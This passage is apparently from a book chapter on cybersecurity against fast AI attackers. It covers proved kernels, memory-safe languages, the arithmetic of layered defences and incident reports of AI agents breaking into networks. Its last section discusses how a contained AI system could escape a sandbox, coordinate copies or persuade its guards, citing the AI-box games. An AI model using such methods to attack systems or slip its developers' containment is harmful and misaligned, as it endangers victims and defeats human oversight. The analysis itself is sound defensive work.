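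Some people who are locked out of their accounts remain hard to verify. An employee abroad who has lost her phone, laptop and hardware key the night before an important meeting will sound just like an impostor with a good story. Her company can make her wait, or ask her to take her passport to a local office. A free email service has no such offices and has never met most of its users, so it has to either shut some rightful owners out for good or let some impostors in.

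## Which safeguards hold however fast the attacker searches?

A passkey won't work on a fake website no matter how many messages the attacker sends, and a long random key defeats guessing at any speed. Few other safeguards hold regardless of the attacker's speed. The main candidates are programs mathematically proven correct, programming languages that rule out certain flaws, and physical gaps between machines. Each depends on assumptions, so a fast attacker's best strategy is to look for a false one.

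### What it means to prove a program

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Suppose a bank's program subtracts a requested withdrawal from the balance if the amount is no more than the balance, and otherwise does nothing. The specification is that a balance of zero or more never falls below zero.

Testing can't practically establish that the balance never falls below zero. If the balance and the amount are both 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing a billion a second would take about 585 years. The proof has only two cases. If the amount is no more than the balance, subtracting it leaves at least zero. If the amount is more, the balance doesn't change, so it is still at least zero. A *proof checker*, a program that accepts only steps allowed by the rules of logic, can confirm the proof almost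 instantly.

An attacker can still steal money by asking to withdraw −100 dollars. The program subtracts −100, which raises the attacker's balance by 100. The balance is still above zero, so the program has met its specification. The bank forgot to require that a withdrawal never increases the balance.

The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic. Computer numbers wrap round when they get too large, as they did in the OpenBSD flaw, so a huge negative withdrawal might still push the balance below zero. A useful proof has to describe the computer's actual arithmetic.

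### A proved kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw there can undo every other protection. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a very small kernel that leaves most of an operating system's work to ordinary programs and keeps them apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. So as long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over with a malformed request.

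The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 11 for work specific to seL4. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they could often crash the kernel or make it insecure.

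Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. They now show that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. They also show that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Commercial electric cars already use seL4.

Heiser, who helped create seL4, says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. At that rate, a program with a specification 100 times as long as seL4's would take 110,000 person-years to verify, compared with 11 for seL4. Dividing the program into 100 separate modules might reduce that to 1,100, though Heiser calls this kind of estimate highly optimistic. Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes, and one change to less than 5% of seL4's code took about a person-year to re-verify.

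The table lists some of the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The processor follows its documentation | A design fault, radiation, or heavy memory use that disturbs neighbouring data |
| The start-up code and hand-written machine instructions are correct | An ordinary programming mistake |
| The system's builder has set the permissions correctly | Two programs that should be separate can change each other's data |
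| The kernel runs on one processor core | The device uses several cores |

AI systems may already have found flaws in unproved seL4 code. In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced a release that mainly fixed problems in versions of the kernel without proofs and in code that the proofs don't cover. The foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of these problems but did not say whether Anthropic's models had found them. It mentioned no flaw in the proved code, as expected if the proofs are sound, but this is weak evidence because we don't know how hard anyone searched that code.

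### An attack on a flying helicopter

DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether such proofs help a real machine. It hired a *red team*, professional hackers who test a system by attacking it, and gave them a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 the red team gained enough control of the original helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by project members.

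Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration of such a takeover at the hacking conference DEF CON. Hackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through its camera and overwrote the keys that protected its radio commands.

Engineers installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and divided its software into compartments, connected only where necessary. The camera software still ran on ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to have flaws, but its compartment had no access to the keys or the flight controls. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team attacked the new version for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera's compartment, and the team could not break out of it. The attackers also had all the code and documentation, so the defence did not depend on secrecy.

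In February 2017 the team used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick to attack the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

Much of the software was unproved, and a six-week attack by people can't show what thousands of AI agents would find in it. The engineers wrote important parts in a language that prevents certain crashes but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, and they used ordinary C code for networking. They had only an informal argument that the pieces together made the aircraft secure. They also excluded radio jamming from the test.

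The software also cannot determine whether a properly authorised command is wise. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the project's drone autopilot checked only that commands were authenticated and correctly formed. Someone who stole the ground station's key could order the drone to fly into a hill, and the autopilot would accept the command.

### Two attacks that the proofs left out

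The WPA2 protocol encrypts the traffic on most home Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. Vanhoef (2017) noted in a talk that researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. Yet in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens described KRACK, an attack they had found on the 14-year-old exchange.

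The encryption combines each message with a stream of numbers made from the key and a counter. It is secure only if the phone never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Suppose the first number in the stream is 7. The phone adds it to the first digit of the message and keeps the last digit of the sum, so a 2 becomes a 9. If the counter then restarts, the next message uses the 7 again, and a 5 becomes a 2. An eavesdropper who knows that the first message began with 2 can work out the 7 and then read the 5.

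Vanhoef and Piessens made devices reinstall a key they were already using, which restarted the counter. The attacker didn't learn the key, so the proof about the exchange was still correct. The proof about the encryption was correct too, but it assumed that the counter never restarted, and nobody had proved that the exchange met that assumption.

Device makers released fixes, but PortSwigger reported a year later that some were flawed. Other researchers then spent about 12 person-months on a proof that covered counter reuse, and found no attack on the repaired protocol's keys between phone and router. An AI system that can quickly try messages in unusual orders could be good at finding other gaps of this kind.

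Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a mismatch between a program and how the processor runs it. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still affects which data is in the *cache*, a small, fast memory.

Suppose a program checks whether a user may see a secret digit, 7. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads the digit and fetches page 7 of a ten-page table. The check fails, so the processor discards the work. But page 7 is still in the cache and loads faster than the others, so a user who times all ten pages can learn the digit, even though the program followed its instructions correctly.

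Proofs about a processor's documented instructions don't cover leaks like Spectre, because the documentation leaves out timing. Members of the seL4 project had measured timing leaks in 2014 and excluded them from their proof of confidentiality. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, acknowledges that its hardware model doesn't capture every way information can escape. The proofs that one program can't change another's data don't require the model to capture them all, so Spectre threatens the kernel's confidentiality but doesn't undermine those proofs.

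Clearing the cache whenever the processor switches between programs reduces such leaks but can slow the computer. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on "time protection", in which the kernel stops one program's use of memory from affecting another's speed.

### Is safety impossible to prove?

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Given any detector, an opponent can write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector calls it harmless and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus, so the detector is wrong either way.

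*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument about a machine far more intelligent than people. It argues that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will harm humans. Any harmless program can be built into a new one that runs it to the end and then causes harm. The new program causes harm only if the original finishes, so a procedure that could always predict harm could also decide whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

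Both arguments are correct, but they apply to procedures that must give the right answer about every program, including programs written to defeat them. A defender can choose which programs to run. No procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes, but Klein and colleagues could prove that every request to seL4's kernel does, because they had designed the kernel to be provable.

A cautious defender can therefore run only programs that come with a proof. This avoids the impossible task, but it means refusing some safe programs. Today the defender would have to refuse almost all existing software, because almost none of it comes with a proof.

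In HACMS, the kernel limited which data the camera software could reach, so the engineers didn't try to predict what the software would do after the red team took it over. A proof of confinement can therefore cover programs that nobody understands. But it covers only the effects named in the specification, and "does not harm humans" is much harder to specify than "does not change this part of memory".

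### Languages that rule out a kind of flaw

A full proof takes too much work for most software, but a programming language can rule out some kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. One part of the system copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96. The extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory, including data that controls which instructions run next. Mythos Preview used the flaw to take full control of a server from the network, without human help.

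C allows such mistakes because it leaves the programmer to check the length. A *memory-safe* language checks the length automatically, or won't compile a program that might break its memory rules. It also prevents a program from using memory after releasing it, another common source of break-ins. An attacker can send any number of oversized messages, and the worst result is normally an error or a crash.

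Google has used one such language, Rust, for much of Android's new code. The yearly number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025, these flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google estimates that Android's Rust code has a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. People have had longer to find flaws in the older code, which may explain some of the difference but could hardly explain all of it.

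The change also seems to have taken Google less effort than one might expect. The company focused on new code instead of rewriting everything. It rolled back Rust changes a quarter as often as changes in the older languages, and reviewing them took 25% less time.

Rust doesn't necessarily prevent flaws unrelated to memory safety, which now make up more than 80% of Android's flaws. A memory-safe login page, for example, can still fail to check the password. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview also found ways to log in to web applications without a password or two-factor code.

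Memory-safe languages also let programmers switch off some checks, which they sometimes have to do when a program works directly with hardware. One such program is a *virtual machine monitor*, which lets several customers of a cloud company share a computer as if each had their own. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a monitor that was written in a memory-safe language and already in use. The flaw was in a section without the usual checks, and it let a customer's virtual machine write outside its permitted memory.

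Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the shared computer. The attacker might also be able to use it as one step in a larger attack, but Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit. One model's failure in April 2026 doesn't show that the flaw is harmless. The language helped here mainly by confining this kind of mistake to a few marked sections, which reviewers can examine much more closely than the whole program. *Rust in Android*, a forum summary of Google's post, mentions a similar flaw in Android's Rust code that Google caught before release.

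### Defences that mainly add work

Much important software will remain in C for years, so engineers add defences that make its flaws harder to exploit. One is the *canary*, a secret value placed next to the space for incoming data. An overflow would change the canary, which the program checks before continuing. Another defence, address randomisation, hides the memory locations an attacker needs.

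Neither protection applied to the FreeBSD flaw. FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's location, and the setting its developers used adds canaries only to functions that hold text, and this space held whole numbers. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone reading the code might have expected a canary to stop the attack. Only an attempt to write an exploit showed that there wasn't one.

The remaining obstacles took effort to overcome but no new idea. The attack required a value with about 4.3 billion possibilities, but the model found that the server would reveal nearly everything needed to calculate it. The attack's data was also too long for the available space, so the model split it across six messages. An outside company had got an older model, Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but with human guidance.

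Linux randomises its kernel's location, but Mythos Preview still combined two, three or four flaws at a time to produce nearly a dozen exploits for attackers who already had an ordinary account on the machine. The attacker's work grows only in proportion to the number of flaws, because he can find them one by one, much as Hobbs set the Bramah padlock's sliders. A chain of four flaws would take eight weeks for a person who needs two weeks per flaw, and twelve hours for an agent that needs three hours per flaw.

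Carlini and colleagues expect safeguards that rely on friction to weaken, but they still recommend what they consider hard barriers. One is a rule that memory can hold either changeable data or runnable instructions, but never both. This stops an attacker from sending in new instructions and running them, but not from running instructions already in the kernel in a different order, which is how the FreeBSD exploit worked. Randomising the kernel's addresses has gaps too, since one flaw the model found is that Linux deliberately gives ordinary programs one of those addresses.

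Defences that work by making attacks tedious are still worth keeping, because an attack that chains several flaws fails if any one of them is missing, and Linux's layered defences stopped the model's attacks over a network. But the strength of these defences depends on how many flaws remain and how well the attacker searches, and defenders can't measure either very well.

### Air gaps and one-way links

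An air gap stops every attack that needs a network connection. But people still have to move information in and out, which is probably how Stuxnet got into Natanz. The Little Bird stored its flight data through a USB port, and the red team designed its virus to enter through that port, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

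Some operators use a one-way link instead, so that nobody has to carry the data. The simplest is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. A power station can send its readings to an office, but the office's end has no light source, so an attacker there can't send anything back through the fibre, whatever software flaws it finds.

A one-way link still lets through everything travelling in the permitted direction. An intruder inside the power station could send false readings or stolen records to the office. On a secret network, a link that only lets data in keeps secrets from leaving through it but still delivers malicious files, which can do damage without sending anything back to the attacker. Researchers have also moved data between unconnected computers using sound, heat and radio signals, though usually slowly and only after infecting the sending machine.

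The main drawback is inconvenience. The receiver can't ask for a lost message again, so the sender has to send every message more than once. If one message in a thousand goes missing, sending each one twice reduces the loss to about one in a million, provided that the losses are independent. Engineers also can't repair the power station's computers from home. Somebody tired of travelling there at night may install a modem that is meant to be temporary, which would remove the guarantee.

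### Could AI make proofs and translations cheaper?

If AI made proofs much easier to write, far more software could have them. AI is well suited to writing proofs, as it is to finding crashes, because software can reject the wrong answers. A proof that passes the checker after 999 failed attempts is as good as one written by an expert. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, and faster searching helps the defender.

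AI systems have written difficult mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, produced machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs about large programs differ because they may involve hundreds of connected facts that change whenever the code does. In March 2026, Heiser still described the method used for most of seL4's verification as labour-intensive and mostly manual.

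Checking the proof doesn't check the specification. A model asked to prove the bank's withdrawal program secure could prove that the balance never falls below zero and miss the negative withdrawals. People would still have to read the specification and think about what it leaves out. seL4's original specification had 4,900 lines, so this is a substantial job even when a machine writes the whole proof.

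AI could also translate old C programs into memory-safe languages. DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR in 2024 to automate translation from C to Rust, and Carlini and colleagues recommend using current models to speed up the move from old systems to safer ones. A translator can take a shortcut by marking large parts of the new program as exempt from Rust's safety checks, in which case the program may keep the old flaws.

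The new program also has to keep the behavior people depend on and change whatever was unsafe. A perfect copy of the FreeBSD code would still accept 400 bytes for a space that holds 96. Tests on ordinary messages wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those messages are short. So someone has to decide which differences are repairs and which are new bugs, and this will take time even if the translation takes minutes.

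*Parsers*, the parts of a program that read incoming data, therefore seem a sensible place to begin. DARPA blames faulty parsers for a significant share of successful attacks. Parsers are often small enough to specify and test thoroughly, and replacing one removes flaws that an attacker can reach without already having access to the machine.

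## Can an intruder be stopped after getting in?

Few organisations can prove the software they depend on correct or rewrite it, so most must assume that an attacker will sometimes get in. A break-in doesn't always become a disaster. GreyNoise saw the PaperCut attacker take control of the whole network at only 12 of his victims. A safeguard can still help by limiting what an intruder does before somebody removes him.

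### What an intruder does next

Suppose an attacker has taken over a receptionist's computer at a hospital and wants the patient records, which that computer can't open. He has to find out which machines hold the records and which accounts can read them. Then he needs more access, such as an administrator's password, to spread from one computer to the next until he reaches the records. Finally he copies them, or scrambles them and demands money.

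| Step | What may reveal the intruder | What may block him |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around | A reception computer asks for a list of every machine | Network zones that reception can't see into |
| Gaining privileges | Many failed logins, or a new administrator account | Accounts with few permissions |
| Spreading | Two computers that never exchanged data start doing so | Separate networks and separate passwords |
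| Taking data | One account reads thousands of records | A daily limit for each account |
| Destroying data | Thousands of files change within minutes | Backups that he can't reach |

An attacker needed only one flaw to get into the hospital, but once inside may need four or five successes in a row. The defenders may be able to stop the attack by blocking just one of those steps.

### The arithmetic of layers

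Suppose five safeguards stand between the reception computer and the records, and each attempt to get past one succeeds with probability p = 0.1. If the safeguards are independent and the intruder gets one attempt at each, his chance of reaching the records is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

An AI agent will keep trying after a failed attempt. If each of five layers blocks 90% of attempts and the agent can try each layer 50 times unnoticed, its chance of getting past any given layer is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, and its chance of getting past all five is about 97%. Five unmonitored layers therefore offer little protection against a persistent intruder.

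Now suppose that the defenders detect each failed attempt with probability q = 0.2, and evict the intruder at once when they do. He can try again only if he fails without anyone noticing, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). His chance of eventually passing a layer is

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 0.1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.36,

and his chance of passing all five is about 0.6%.

| Chance of detecting each failed attempt | Intruder's chance of passing all five layers |
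|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, given enough time |
| 1% | 65% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.02% |

These figures already allow for unlimited attempts, so persistence doesn't improve the intruder's odds. The defenders can miss four out of five failed attempts and still stop him more than 99% of the time.

The calculation understates the risk if one flaw opens several layers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the intruder finds a password that works on every layer. His chance of getting through all five rises from 0.6% to about 1.6%. Adding a sixth layer would lower it only to about 1.2%, and even a hundred layers would leave it at 1%.

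Shared flaws of this kind are common. CISA had its red team attack two organisations at the same time and published the results in August 2026. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the team got onto four workstations at a government services body. The organisation's certificate service, which issues digital proofs of identity, let any user request a certificate in somebody else's name. The team requested certificates for privileged accounts and took over the Windows domain, which controls who may log in to which machine, so every layer of security that relied on the domain failed at once.

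A service provider for Flemish municipalities made a similar mistake. According to the security company Secutec, an attacker using an AI agent stole data about residents and staff of 82 municipalities (Lahousse, 2026, *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*). The provider had put its management system on the open internet behind a weak password. It had not encrypted the files or separated one municipality's data from another's.

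### How fast do intruders spread?

The formula assumes that defenders evict an intruder as soon as they detect it. In practice, eviction takes time, and a fast intruder can do more in that time.

The security company CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another machine. In its annual reports, the average for criminal intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders, so it benefits from alarming figures. The average also covers only intrusions that the company observed and in which the intruder reached another machine.

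Some of the best evidence about AI agents comes from attacks with ARTEX, a free program for testing networks. Its six specialised agents use an outside language model to turn an operator's goal into commands. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*, a Japanese account of findings by Google and the FBI, reports that in one campaign attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. CrowdStrike's figure of 29 minutes is shorter than four hours, but it covers only the time to the first move to a second machine, which happens much earlier than deep access.

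Other cases vary widely. Ankura (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that took roughly 72 hours to gain broad control of a large cloud system. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents did work that the company says would normally take human operators around two weeks.

The time between commands is easier to compare. Lahousse reports that in some of the attacks Unit 42 examined, the median gap was 23.9 seconds under human control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. The table applies those speeds to the five layers. It assumes that an alarm sounds when the intruder enters, that each command has a 10% chance of breaching the next layer, and that the defenders cut the intruder off after a fixed time.

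| Time until the defenders cut him off | Person: commands | Person: chance of passing all five | Agent: commands | Agent: chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50 | 57% | 857 | Almost 100% |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 0.001% | 85 | 94% |
| 10 seconds | 0 | 0% | 7 | 0.02% |

Most commands in real intrusions only gather information, so the table overstates both intruders' chances. But it suggests why a response that is excellent against a person may be useless against an agent.

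The second organisation in CISA's test, a water company, was about as quick as human defenders can be. Its staff caught the red team's first programs and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The testers then had to continue from an *assumed breach*, starting inside the network as if an attack had succeeded. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that the staff also intercepted part of this attack from inside.

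Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, counts the water company's result as a pass. That seems fair for the entry attempts, but the red team still took over the company's Windows domain from its new starting point and reached the company's most sensitive systems. A real attacker, even a human one, might have needed only one foothold that the staff had missed.

### The break-in at the Dutch institute

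The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer organisation that finds software flaws and warns the people affected. On 21 September 2026 an attacker broke into it through Zammad, the program that ran its helpdesk. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the attacker used two zero-days. The first allowed the attacker to run code on the server without logging in, and the second gave complete control of the server. DIVD says gaining that control took seconds because an AI agent was doing the work. The agent then got into other services from the server and copied data.

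Symantec analysed the institute's own report on the incident and found, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. At 1.4 seconds a command, an agent could have sent about 49,000 commands during those 19 hours. The times fit DIVD's case list, which shows that the case was opened on 22 September under the name "When, not if...".

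A better detector would have saved the institute at most 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours. The obvious way to save time was to act sooner after the alarm. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, advises organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to cut off systems and accounts. This matters especially for volunteers, who may be asleep or at their day jobs.

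The intruder did not get everything, even with so much time. The institute credits its staff and its network segmentation, the division of a network into zones with restricted traffic between them. The staff didn't start responding for 19 hours, so until then it was probably mainly segmentation that limited the intruder, along with the agent's own mistakes. The attacker did get volunteers' email addresses and possibly other contact details. At the end of September the institute was still following up signs of compromise, so the damage may have been greater than it then knew.

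### Are AI agents easy to catch?

The institute called the attack "loud and very very messy". Clubic's *Une IA autonome s'introduit chez des experts en cybersécurité* reports that the agent disrupted its own attempt to intercept logins when it also started guessing passwords on many accounts. It wrote long comments in its scripts, some justifying its actions, and these helped the investigators reconstruct the attack.

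Other agents have been just as conspicuous. @IT reports that ARTEX produced 27 events in 23 seconds while checking a stolen cloud account's permissions. In another intrusion, its agents seem to have overwritten each other's work, and in a third, it used a company's notification system to send a test email to more than 1,300 employees. According to Help Net Security, Google says such programs currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

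Agents also get stuck. @IT reports that some cloud operations failed because the stolen account lacked permission, and that protective software on individual computers blocked attempts to spread. According to Lahousse, the security company Eye Security concluded that AI agents get around missing or weak safeguards but don't break sound ones. Eye Security sells protection, and its conclusion is about the attacks it saw. The two Zammad flaws are a partial counterexample, because no patch was available for the institute to install.

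There are two reasons to give this evidence less weight. Investigators find noisy agents more easily than quiet ones, so the known cases would look noisy even if many agents were not. Noise also matters little to an attacker who doesn't mind losing most targets. Lahousse describes a criminal whose agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a data-analysis program, and took over 1,093 of them. That is only 5.5%, but according to his records the model cost about $27, or two and a half cents per installation taken over.

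Google expects agents to become stealthier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that in mid-November Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, so by May 2027 at the latest. There are early signs of greater stealth. The security company NVISO found that ARTEX had installed a hidden program giving an attacker long-term access to a Belgian organisation, though NVISO thinks the operator told it to. Darktrace, which sells software that looks for unusual behaviour, cites AISI tests in *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) in which agents adapted after being detected.

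An agent would have to give up some of its speed to avoid detection. To match the human pace in Unit 42's figures, it would have to work about 17 times more slowly, which would give defenders back much of their time to react. Watching for bursts of activity is therefore useful even if no agent ever sets off the alarm. But the attacker could still run many of these slower agents at once.

### Disconnecting machines automatically

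People can't reliably respond within ten seconds, but software can. Automatic isolation cuts a computer off from the network, or suspends an account, as soon as its behaviour looks like an attack. In the toy calculation, responding in ten seconds instead of two minutes reduces an agent's chance of success from 94% to 0.02%.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and the software wrongly isolates each one about once in a thousand days. Ten employees a day would lose their connection, or 3,650 a year. If the software also caught two real intruders a year, there would be 1,825 false alarms for each one. A receptionist might lose half an hour's work each time, but cutting off a hospital's medicines database could harm patients. So it makes sense to isolate ordinary computers automatically but start with a less drastic step for critical ones, such as blocking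 only new connections.

When every alarm goes to a person, real ones can be missed. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* says that the government body in CISA's test raised alerts similar to the water company's, but lost them among thousands of harmless ones. Its analysts closed one genuine alert as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server. The red team eventually read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several systems raised signals, but nobody connected them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

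An attacker can also trigger an automatic defence on purpose. Many companies lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Microsoft counted up to 2,900 failed logins a minute in one ARTEX campaign. At that rate, an attacker who wanted to cause disruption could lock 580 accounts a minute under a five-attempt rule. One remedy is to limit the defence, for example by letting it isolate 20 machines an hour before a person has to approve more. But if an intruder reached 200 machines in that hour, the defence could isolate only 20 of them without approval.

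If the automatic defender is a language model, an attacker may be able to deceive it. Google reported in September that a criminal group had found a way to make AI-based scanners skip its malicious code, according to ynet's *גוגל*. A model may also refuse to help because of its developer's restrictions. When Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to analyse the intruders' exploits, these restrictions treated the request like an attempt to launch an attack.

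Defenders can also use deception. Eye Security found a phrase in ARTEX's code that makes the agent abandon a target, and had a customer's web filter reply with that phrase. The attack traffic fell, whereas an ordinary refusal tended to make the agent keep trying. The trick probably won't work for long, because attackers can remove the phrase once they know about it.

### Limits that don't need an alarm

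Some safeguards restrict an intruder even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. One is *least privilege*, which means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. If a reception account can't read patient records, an intruder using that account can't read them either, no matter how many requests it sends. This works however fast the intruder is, as long as the permissions are set correctly and the intruder can't take over an account with more of them.

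Keeping permissions right is tedious because people who change jobs keep their old access until somebody removes it. At the government body CISA tested, the red team found readable passwords on an administrator's computer and cloud access keys that never expired. Keys that expire after an hour are safer, though an agent sending a command every 1.4 seconds can still send more than 2,500 in that time.

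A *decoy* is a fake password, file or server that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder, so it produces few false alarms. Suppose an intruder finds 25 passwords, five of which are decoys, and tries five at random. He has about a 71% chance of picking at least one decoy, and if he tries all 25, he is certain to. Decoys therefore work best against an attacker who tries everything. A cautious agent might learn to recognise them, but checking would take time, and it might avoid some real passwords by mistake.

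Limiting how much data an account can read, and how quickly, slows theft. The FBI reported that attackers using ARTEX took the personal data of about 67,000 people from a South Korean financial institution. If each account could read only 500 customers' records a day, an intruder with one stolen account would need 134 days to collect that many. An intruder with 134 stolen accounts could do it in one day, so the company also has to count records read across all its accounts. Mandiant recommends similar limits on the number of messages a business application can send, which would have kept that test email from reaching all 1,300 people.

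Some legitimate jobs will exceed any useful limit. A bank, for example, has to write to all its customers when its terms change, and the account that sends those messages becomes an attractive target. The bank can require two people to check and approve each large job separately.

The best protection against data destruction is a backup that the intruder can't reach, such as a disk in a locked cupboard or storage that blocks changes and deletions until a set date. A hospital that disconnects a complete copy every Sunday loses at most a week's data, however quickly the intruder erases the rest. Slammer's victims recovered easily partly because the worm erased nothing, but an intruder who wants a ransom may not leave the data intact.

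A backup service that stays online can give an intruder a way in. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) says that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 downstream organisations. Offline copies avoid this problem but take work to make, and an organisation that has never practised restoring them may need weeks to do so. If an intruder has been quietly altering records for months, recent backups will contain the alterations too, so the organisation also has to keep some older copies. Backups can't undo a theft, because the thief still has a copy of the data to sell even if a hospital restores every patient record within a day.

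## What if the attacker is the AI system being contained?

An AI system under test is already running on its developer's computers, so it doesn't have to break in the way someone attacking a hospital's network would. This removes some of the protection that works against outsiders, but it also gives the developer some advantages that a hospital doesn't have.

### What changes when the attacker starts inside

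Developers usually run a new model's commands in a sandbox, in this case an isolated virtual computer. A sandbox that let nothing in or out would be the most secure, but the model inside would be useless because nobody could give it tasks or read its answers. A model that writes programs also often needs to install other people's software. OpenAI, for example, let its sandboxed models fetch software from a store on its own network so that they wouldn't need the internet. The model can look for flaws in any such opening.

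The contained system may have some information about the safeguards, because researchers publish papers on how they test and monitor models. It also exchanges text with the people who guard it, so it could mislead them.

Developers often run many copies of a model at once, so one of them may find a way out that any given copy would almost certainly miss. If the copies can also pass messages to each other, one copy's success may let the others escape too.

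On the other hand, the developer can stop the system, lock away every copy and retrain it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. The developer can read this reasoning, whereas a defender can't read a human attacker's thoughts. But reading it helps only if it reflects what the model is going to do.

### The AI-box games

Bostrom worried that a superintelligent machine could talk its way out of confinement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had tried to test this in 2002 with a game in which one person played a confined AI and another played a gatekeeper who could release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the AI player paid the gatekeeper a small sum if he did not release the AI.

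Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. The players agreed beforehand only on a minimum time and on keeping everything except the outcome secret. Under the fuller rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but has to keep talking.

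Yudkowsky got out both times, as his refusal to tell readers "how I did it" implies. In a 2008 essay he reported playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player, Tuxedage, claims two wins and proposes different rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing player's account.

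Such a small number of games proves little, because a player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would still win the first two 9% of the time. Yudkowsky also wanted gatekeepers who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, so the sample wasn't random. And people may be keener to write about a surprising release than about two hours of refusals.

Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret so that readers wouldn't look at it and decide that it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also means nobody can check whether the argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might give in because he wants the public to take the danger seriously and loses only $10. A real guard could lose his job, but he could also walk away or ask a colleague, which the game's rules forbid.

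Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they are evidence against the claim that a determined person can always say no. Because no machine far more persuasive than any human took part, they can't show what one would achieve.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

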